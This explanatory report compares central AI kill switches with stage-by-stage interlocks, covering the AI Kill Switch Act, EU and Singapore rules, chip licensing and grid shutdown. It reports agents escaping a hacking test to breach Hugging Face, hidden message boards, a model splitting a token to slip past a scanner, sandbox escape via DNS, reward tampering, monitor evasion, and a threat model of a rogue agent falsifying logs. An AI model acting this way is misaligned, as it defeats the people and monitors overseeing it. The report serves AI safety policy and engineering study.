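The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue a rule. The rule must require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

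- stop inference, meaning that the model no longer produces answers;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The German broadcaster DW explains that this would mean disabling or throttling technical processes, and that nobody would install a physical switch.

The bill tells the department only to consider requiring a graduated response, although its sponsors describe it as establishing one. The measures it lists include slowing the model's answers, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For a hospital supplier, the backup option would matter most because it keeps deliveries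 moving while the faulty version is off.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
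- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires harm, so the department could act against a system that had hidden something from its monitors but hurt nobody. The department could not issue an emergency order merely because an incident seemed likely.

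A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or other forensic work. Preserving the weights and telemetry matters because deleting a dangerous model in a panic would also delete the evidence of what went wrong.

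The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Apart from these appeals, the text has no procedure for lifting an order, so it covers stopping in much more detail than restarting. It also sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown, which must happen "as soon as practicable". Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

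The bill covers few companies. It applies only if the computing power used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The hospital supplier would not be covered, though the developer of a model its agents use might be.

The sponsors' press release presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face incident, but the bill might not have covered that incident. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment,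 but the text does not settle whether it did.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it.

A separate Senate bill has also stalled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the measure would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems and no vote was in sight. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. A single senator can defeat such a request, and Rand Paul, a Republican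 from Kentucky, objected on 16 September. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul calling it "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day on the Senate floor.

### Europe, Singapore, Microsoft and OpenAI

The "stop" button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues quote, is a narrower requirement. The people overseeing a high-risk system must also be able to intervene in its operation and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This duty applies to each high-risk system separately, so a company with thirty of them could comply with thirty buttons and no central command. Article 14 belongs to the same group of requirements as Article 12 on logging, so the same postponement should apply, and the ordering agent would probably fall outside Article 14 too.

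The companion report to the Singapore Consensus goes further on what stopping should achieve, though it is not law. Its principle of interruptibility is that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It makes developers responsible for building the stop mechanisms, and the companies that deploy agents responsible for deciding how serious an anomaly must be before somebody intervenes. Whoever controls the agent's environment must undo the agent's effects on it where necessary.

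Undoing agents' actions is the hardest of these. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as one unit. On the example platform, a single command could then cancel the glove order, the reservation and the lorries. The report also cites a Chinese framework that calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations, which comes closest to the central-stop view. However, these are mostly recommendations and product descriptions. The report acknowledges that the evidence behind its ten principles varies considerably, and it leaves the safe retirement of agents, including revoking their credentials and terminating their sub-agents, to future work.

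Microsoft has approached the problem through its models' behaviour. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft intended to keep humans in control and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the draft is a constitution of sorts for those models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026).

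A model that accepts shutdown makes a central stop easier to operate but cannot replace it, because the operator needs the stop most when the model isn't behaving as its makers intended. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive argues that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised. He also argues that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

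OpenAI is building something close to the full design for one stage of its platform. Its technical report describes planned tools that will find and halt evaluation work across the company, selected by workload, agent or type of evaluation. In July, responders had to do this without such a tool. They began stopping the active runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and disabling it across the research environment. By the next day they had blocked all new launches. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or terminate work and who may approve restoring it, which would provide the separate rights described above.

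OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond. A monitoring tool raised an alert, responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, although they had the information and could have had the run stopped. A central stop makes it easier to halt a run, but somebody still has to decide to halt it, and that takes clear rules about which behaviour requires a halt. OpenAI says it is writing such rules.

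### Putting the stop in the chip

Every enforcement point so far has been software, which an intruder or a capable agent might alter. Some supporters of a central stop would therefore place it in the hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, under which each AI chip would need a valid operating licence to run.

In one possible design for a lease enforced by hardware, the chip holds a key for checking signatures, and an authority sends it a signed licence for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip stops working until a new one arrives. The authority can therefore stop the chip by withholding the next licence, without having to know which programs are running or get a message through to any of them.

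Withholding the licence could stop copies of a model that the developer no longer controls, because stolen weights also need chips to run. But a chip that runs the glove forecasts may also plan the blood deliveries, and withholding its licence would stop both. The scheme also depends on nearly universal adoption, since an agent could move to unlicensed chips. According to Axios, CNAS suggested that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips contain the mechanism. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS judged that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.

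The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is sometimes mentioned alongside this idea, but it was meant to help the US government detect smuggling. As introduced, it called for exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. Location checks alone would not create a kill switch, because a chip whose location can be verified can still run without anyone's permission. The checks could, however, help the authorities find the building that contains a rogue system.

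### Cutting the power

If every other method fails, somebody could cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, examines whether US authorities could do this. The paper places this last in a sequence of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
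|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily; revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
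| 4 | Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

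Failures on different rungs may have a common cause. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that would carry it out, or feed its operators false monitoring data. They conclude that all the upper rungs failing together need not be a coincidence, because an adversarial system would try to make that happen.

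In their main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The firm's logs look normal because the agent has falsified them. The original developer cannot shut the model down because its contract gave it no control over the firm's version or the hardware.

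The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply to this agent either. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system, and the developer might be a covered company but does not operate the copy that has gone wrong. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

The paper finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the officials' realistic option would be to go to court. They would first have to locate the agent, which may be difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. The paper also concedes that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself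 elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

Backup power is the most concrete obstacle to shutting down a data centre by disconnecting it from the grid. In two recent events, on-site supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Operators install batteries and generators to keep the service running through a power cut, and the equipment works the same way whether the cut is accidental or ordered. Colgan and colleagues therefore call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

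A company that owns its server room can cut the power more easily than a government can, because it can fit a switch between the backup supply and the machines. The government would need someone to shut off the generators as well as the grid supply. That person would normally be the data-centre operator, whose refusal or absence may be why officials turned to the grid.

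## The case for an interlock at every stage

Somebody who cuts the power to a data centre can respond to harm only after it has begun and somebody has noticed it. People who favour local interlocks think every kill switch has this weakness, however well engineers build the command and the channel that carries it. They would rather block the unsafe step before the next stage can build on it.

Smith's opinion article *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (2026) is subtitled "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." OpenAI drew a milder lesson from the Hugging Face incident, concluding in its August 2026 technical report that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. An intruder, or a group of agents, would then have to defeat all of them at once. A kill switch still has a place in that scheme as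 one of the controls that limit damage, but the scheme works only to the extent that the controls are independent.

The report also gives a good example of one stage inheriting a fault from another. OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The agents' message board began during a training run in May, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this sort of unauthorised communication. Engineers removed the notes when they rebuilt the package server in July, but a model trained while the old board was in use still had the behaviour, and agents running that model built a new board.

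Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of the link between faulty training and later misbehaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (sets of tasks with automatic graders) in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model without that training misbehaved less. The test used one model with simulated tools, so it doesn't show how often faulty tasks lead to real break-outs, but it is still a good reason to catch faulty tasks before they are used in training.

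### From ingestion to agent tools

The builders of an interlock have to decide what it senses, what it blocks, what happens if it fails, and who may reset it.

At ingestion, a program can check a new file before anything else may read it. The source check compares the sender's account with a list of permitted suppliers of that data. The signature check uses the sender's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the sender signed it. The schema check confirms that the file has the expected columns, types and units. A file that fails any check goes into quarantine, a separate store that training jobs cannot read.

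The March file would have passed the source and signature checks, since a genuine warehouse sent it and nobody tampered with it. It would have passed the schema check too, unless the schema included a column for units. Only the comparison with the previous year's figures would have caught it.

Ingestion checks should run on an isolated machine that holds no secrets, because a dataset can expose secrets on the machine that processes it. On 11 July, according to OpenAI, one of its agents published a dataset on Hugging Face in a file format that lets a dataset refer to data stored in another file. When a Hugging Face server processed the dataset, it followed a reference to its own settings and returned them, including credentials.

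The job scheduler is the natural place for a training interlock. It can block a job unless every input file has cleared quarantine and the job has a named owner and a budget. Once the job is running, trips can stop it if it exceeds its budget, contacts an address outside its permitted list, or behaves strangely.

Strange behaviour is the hardest of these to define. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic rolled the run back three days, to a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this, and changed the training environments. A forecasting model is much easier to check, because a program can compare each checkpoint's forecasts with last year's consumption.

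An evaluation should not start until the platform has confirmed that the sandbox is sealed and the monitor is working. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that occurred without this check. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the test machines had live internet access, although the models had been told in their prompt that they had none. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July while reviewing 141,006 runs. It concluded that validating every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

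To confirm isolation, a program inside the sandbox can try every route to the outside world and block the run if any of them works. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that was working in a training sandbox on 20 September. The model could not connect to the big search engines, but it could still reach the service that turns domain names into network addresses. Through that service, it sent questions to a public chatbot and got at least one answer. A program that tested only web addresses would have wrongly reported this sandbox as isolated. Testing the monitor is simpler because the program only has to stage a fake violation and wait for the alert.

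The platform should also confirm that the task is solvable. Anthropic asks its outside testers to do this because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way, which may lie outside the test. Figures from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, support this advice. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

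At release, the registry should accept a model version only with a signature that covers the tested checkpoint, the recorded test results, and the approval of two people, at least one of them from outside the team that built it. Each serving machine should verify the signature again when it loads the model, so that nobody can bypass the registry by copying a file. If the signing service fails, new releases have to wait. The previous version's signature must remain valid in the meantime, because an operator who needs to go back to that version during an outage can't wait for a new signature.

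A staged rollout then gives the new version a small share of the work, perhaps 1%, and raises the share only while the results stay within set limits. If they don't, a program returns the work to the old version without waiting for a person. The small share limits the damage but also gives the company less evidence about the new version. If a fault affects one request in 200 and the new version answers 100 requests a day, the chance that the fault appears on the first day is about 39%, and it takes about six days for that chance to reach 95%.

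The choice of requests also matters. If the company tries version 7 only at a warehouse that counted its gloves correctly, the trial will not reveal the problem. The company could draw requests at random from all the warehouses, or it could run both versions on every request, compare their answers, and act only on the old version's.

On the serving fleet, filters reject individual requests or answers, and rate limits cap how much each caller can request. A circuit breaker cuts off a component that keeps failing. It counts recent failures and passes requests through while the count is low. Above a threshold it opens, and callers immediately receive an error or a substitute, such as yesterday's forecast. After a set delay it lets a few trial requests through, and it closes again if they succeed.

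An ordinary breaker counts errors and timeouts. Version 7 responded promptly, so it would never have tripped one. The company would have to count implausible answers as failures too, for example any forecast above ten times a warehouse's previous peak. It would also have to change how the breaker resets. Automatic resetting suits a network fault, which often clears by itself, but a model that forecasts glove consumption wrongly will still do so a minute later.

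At the agent stage, the ordering agent should hold a credential that works only at the suppliers' ordering sites, only up to a set sum, and only for an hour or so. Any action the company can't easily undo, such as a payment, should pass a further check first. Engineers disagree about whether a fixed rule or another model should do the checking. In *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, Ewing (2026) argues that a model judging another model is only one guessing system checking another, and that every action should have to match an explicit list of permitted operations. Ewing, who built a commercial product that works this way, gives its median delay as 4.83 milliseconds.

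OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That counts against Ewing's claim that such checks are useless, although OpenAI was testing against an incident it already understood. Fixed rules also have gaps. For example, an agent with permission to place orders can order two million gloves unless somebody has also written a limit on quantity. The two methods miss different things, so expensive actions should probably go through both. When either method holds an action, it must also hold everything else the agent planned in the same step, which the approval gates in Khan's tests failed to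 do.

The table gives one possible arrangement for the example platform. Most checks fail closed, because a late file or an idle training job does little harm. Serving uses a mix of failing closed and failing open, because hospitals depend on the deliveries.

| Stage | What the interlock senses | What it blocks | If the check itself breaks | Who may reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Source, signature, schema, plausible values | Any use of the file outside quarantine | New files wait; jobs use the last accepted data | The owner of that data, but not whoever loaded the file |
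| Training | Cleared inputs, budget, network connections, behaviour at each checkpoint | The start of the job, or further training | The run pauses at its latest checkpoint | Somebody outside the training team |
| Evaluation | Sealed sandbox, working monitor, solvable tasks | The start of the run, or the next tool call | The run does not start, or pauses | Security staff |
| Release | Signature, test results, two approvals | Entry to the registry, and loading | The previous version stays in service | Both approvers, after a new test |
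| Rollout | Differences from the previous version's results | A larger share of the work | All work returns to the previous version | The release approvers |
| Serving | Errors, request rates, implausible answers | An answer, a caller or a model version | Spending agents get the last good forecast; internal reports continue with a warning | A timer after a network fault; the duty engineer after wrong answers |
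| Agent tool use | Type of action, destination, sum, running total | The action and others planned in the same step | The agent may read but not order or pay | The manager responsible for the spending |

### One bad file, caught early or late

The cost of the March file depends on how far it travels before something stops it.

| Where the company catches it | What catches it | Cleanup, in addition to everything in the rows above |
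|---|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Comparison with last year's figures | A call to the warehouse and a corrected file |
| Training | Comparison of a checkpoint's forecasts with last year's consumption | A new training run; a search for copies of the file |
| Evaluation | Test against suppliers' invoices | New test data, since the old rows came from the same file |
| Release | Rule against training and testing on rows from one file | A second round of approvals |
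| Rollout | Comparison with the previous version | A review of the few orders that relied on version 7 |
| Serving | Limit on implausible forecasts | Nine machines, a cache and the warehouse tablets; a review of every order since release |
| Agent tool use | Cap on the day's spending | Orders below the cap that have already gone out; lorries booked to carry them |
| Nowhere | The supplier's telephone call | Two million gloves; forty queued orders; the courier token; the midnight reservation |

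The harm from the mistake increases most when version 7 starts answering live requests. Until then, the mistake wastes only computation and staff time and stays inside the company's systems. Afterwards, other programs and companies act on the forecasts, and somebody has to find out which of those actions were wrong.

The later checks are also cruder. Almost any of them would catch a hundredfold error. But if the warehouse had overstated its gloves by 15%, the rollout comparison, the serving limit and the spending cap would probably have let the orders through, and the company would have bought slightly too many gloves every month. Only a careful check at ingestion or a test against invoices would have had much chance of catching the smaller error.

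Real cleanups have followed a similar course, though the cases differ too much to compare strictly. Anthropic lost three days of training to the behaviour it spotted in February. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for faults ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks, and required a new certification before a repaired environment could enter another run.

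After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to shut down models that were already running. By 23 July, its staff had reported that every workload using the responsible model's family was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint from that family, which had been handling a little traffic. It also had to stop training and running the models derived from the responsible one.

### Monitoring as a condition for starting a run

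In August 2026 OpenAI made monitoring a precondition for any RL training or evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After determining on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools.

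The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the model's written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

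Under the new rule, an uncertain case ends in a pause, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted security staff over a day ahead of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, extends the idea from single runs to whole training programmes. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run may continue. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines, that a member of another team must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing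 these rules when it published them.

The veto is stronger than the release gate OpenAI set out in 2025. That version of its Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development too for models with Critical capability. An internal advisory group reviewed the safeguards, but the company's leaders made the final decision and could overrule the group's recommendations. With individual vetoes, one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. But all the reviewers still work for OpenAI, and Zinner questions whether a laboratory that lost control of a model should alone decide when it is safe to try again.

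Other organisations have adopted similar gates for evaluation. Anthropic now runs a classifier that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also wants its outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a new approach to test design.

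GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example for release and serving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use, and monitoring of all outside use that involves tools. One of OpenAI's new tests, based on last summer's Hugging Face incident, measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring about a repeat of that incident, but less so about a different one.

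OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for outside customers. This is close to what supporters of local interlocks want.

### Delay and false alarms

The more gates a job has to pass, the more likely it is to be stopped wrongly. If each of seven gates wrongly blocks 2% of sound jobs, and their errors are independent, about 13% of sound jobs will be stopped at least once and have to wait for somebody to clear them.

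OpenAI's rule gives some idea of how much computing and time a single strong gate can require. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. While installing its new safeguards, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal."

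False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Anthropic found cases in which its automated monitors flagged a faulty training environment but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in use longer than it should have. A gate with a careless reviewer may be worse than no gate, because everyone downstream assumes that someone has checked.

Supporters of interlocks reply that engineers can reduce these drawbacks. OpenAI runs its low-compute detectors on everything and its high-compute investigators only on what the detectors flag. A company can also make each stop small and easy to clear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. When it detects a possible problem, it pauses only that session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let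 the agent continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

These replies seem adequate for the example platform, where a false alarm usually delays a file or a training job. They are weaker for a company rushing to release a model, because every delay gives a manager a reason to ask for an exemption.

### Gates that teams switch off

Teams often switch off interlocks for the most dangerous tests. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Its reasoning monitors weren't running on those tests either. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model. The problem may be common. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that, according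 to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

The best reply is that only some safeguards would spoil the measurement. A filter that blocks hacking tasks makes a test of hacking ability meaningless. A monitor that ends the run when the model leaves the sandbox has no effect on a model that stays inside, so a team has no scientific reason to disable it. Some safeguards fall in between. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Leaving those out may show more accurately what a model can do, but the test then needs much stronger containment.

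A platform can also control exemptions from its safeguards. The scheduler could refuse to start a run with any safeguard off unless the exemption has a named approver and an expiry time, and the sandbox and monitor pass their checks. Anthropic is building similar controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than its new measures provide.

Someone also has to look for runs that never went through the scheduler. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test specific claims about their monitoring. The first claim on their list is that monitors cover every context in which the company uses its models internally. Testing that claim before July would have found the ExploitGym runs.

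### Harm from permitted steps

A sequence of actions can do harm even if every action is permitted. The ordering agent might buy two million gloves in forty orders, each below the limit. Ewing raises the same problem for chains of agents that pass on their permissions, where each action looks acceptable but the combined result is a catastrophe.

OpenAI saw something close to this in a model built for long tasks. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token in its code. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both included open statements that this was meant to get past the scanner.

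A check at the start of the task would not have helped much. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports a similar criticism of OpenAI's July tests by Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks the company relied on a single assessment at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. Each time the agent gains a capability, a person or a system should reassess what it can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. On the example platform, starting a child agent or receiving a new credential could trigger that reassessment.

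OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sessions as well as individual actions. It replayed a small set of cases in which the long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on, and reports that they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged all the misses to be of low severity, though other companies might disagree about one of them. In that case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

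Monitoring whole sessions also makes the interlocks less local. A check on one order can run beside the ordering agent without outside information, but a monitor that follows the agent, its child agents and their orders across several systems needs linked traces from all of those systems. It therefore becomes a shared service with some of the reach of a central stop. Supporters of local interlocks can accept this, but they can no longer claim that each stage's interlock works independently.

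Newer models may also be harder for such a monitor to read. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Even so, a monitor should rely on what an agent does at least as much as on what it writes. The hospital supplier can take the ordering agent's daily total from the suppliers' and the bank's own records, and the forty instalments would trip a cap on that total, whatever reasons the agent gave for them.

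## The case that a central halt is itself a hazard

If the ordering agent's spending cap trips by mistake, some gloves arrive late, but a mistaken halt of the whole platform by the duty officer also stops blood deliveries. Critics of central stops think supporters pay too little attention to such accidents. A switch that can stop everything can be triggered by mistake, stolen by an intruder or abused by its lawful holder. Everyone who relies on the service faces those risks, including customers who don't know the switch exists.

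Requiring a second person's approval guards against mistakes and a single stolen password. It does little to stop officials who are authorized to halt a service and do so for a bad reason, so the objections to a central halt are partly about engineering and partly about law.

### Backdoors and stolen switches

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that any mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a weakness built into a system on purpose, which defenders must then protect. As AI agents spread into banking, power grids and water systems, the same point of failure would spread with them. The writer also doubts that foreign governments will want to run American agents that American companies must always be able to turn off.

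The precedent in the title is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. According to the article, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit that access. The writer concedes that the analogy is limited, because the Clipper Chip put secrecy at risk and a kill switch puts availability at risk. The history also fits the argument less well than the article suggests. The best-known flaw of 1994, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published, let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. An equivalent flaw in a kill switch would stop it from working when needed, rather than let an unauthorised party use it.

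"Backdoor" is also an odd word for an ability AI companies already have. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours, without a new switch. A law requiring companies to keep this ability would probably still add some risk, but only to the extent that a fast, documented command is more useful to a thief than a procedure that needs several engineers.

The objection is stronger for chips, because a chip maker has no comparable control over chips it has already sold. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, says that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the processors' uses. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that David Reber of Nvidia compared a kill switch to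 buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He would rely on layered safeguards, independent testing and the user's consent.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such a switch, since it sells chips abroad and foreign buyers would not welcome one. But its list of machines is a fair point. A halt aimed at one type of chip could stop a hospital scanner as easily as a rogue agent, and a flaw in the hardware would be hard to fix after the chip is sold.

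The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an opinion article by writers who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists. They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its operators. They think a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on testing, security by design and resilience. Their scenario does expose a weakness in some designs, because an AI that has locked operators out of its servers may also have locked them out of the switch. This objection applies less to a switch that the AI's servers do not control.

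The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September for a different reason, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The reason given in the headline is that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. This objection is that the switch would be useless, but it also strengthens the concern about danger, because a country that could stop only its own systems would suffer all the disruption from false alarms and get only part of the protection.

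*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. All three questions had been in dispute four months earlier, when the US government in effect shut down two models worldwide.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had just released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

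| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | The Commerce Department's order arrives; Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over it |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
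| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |

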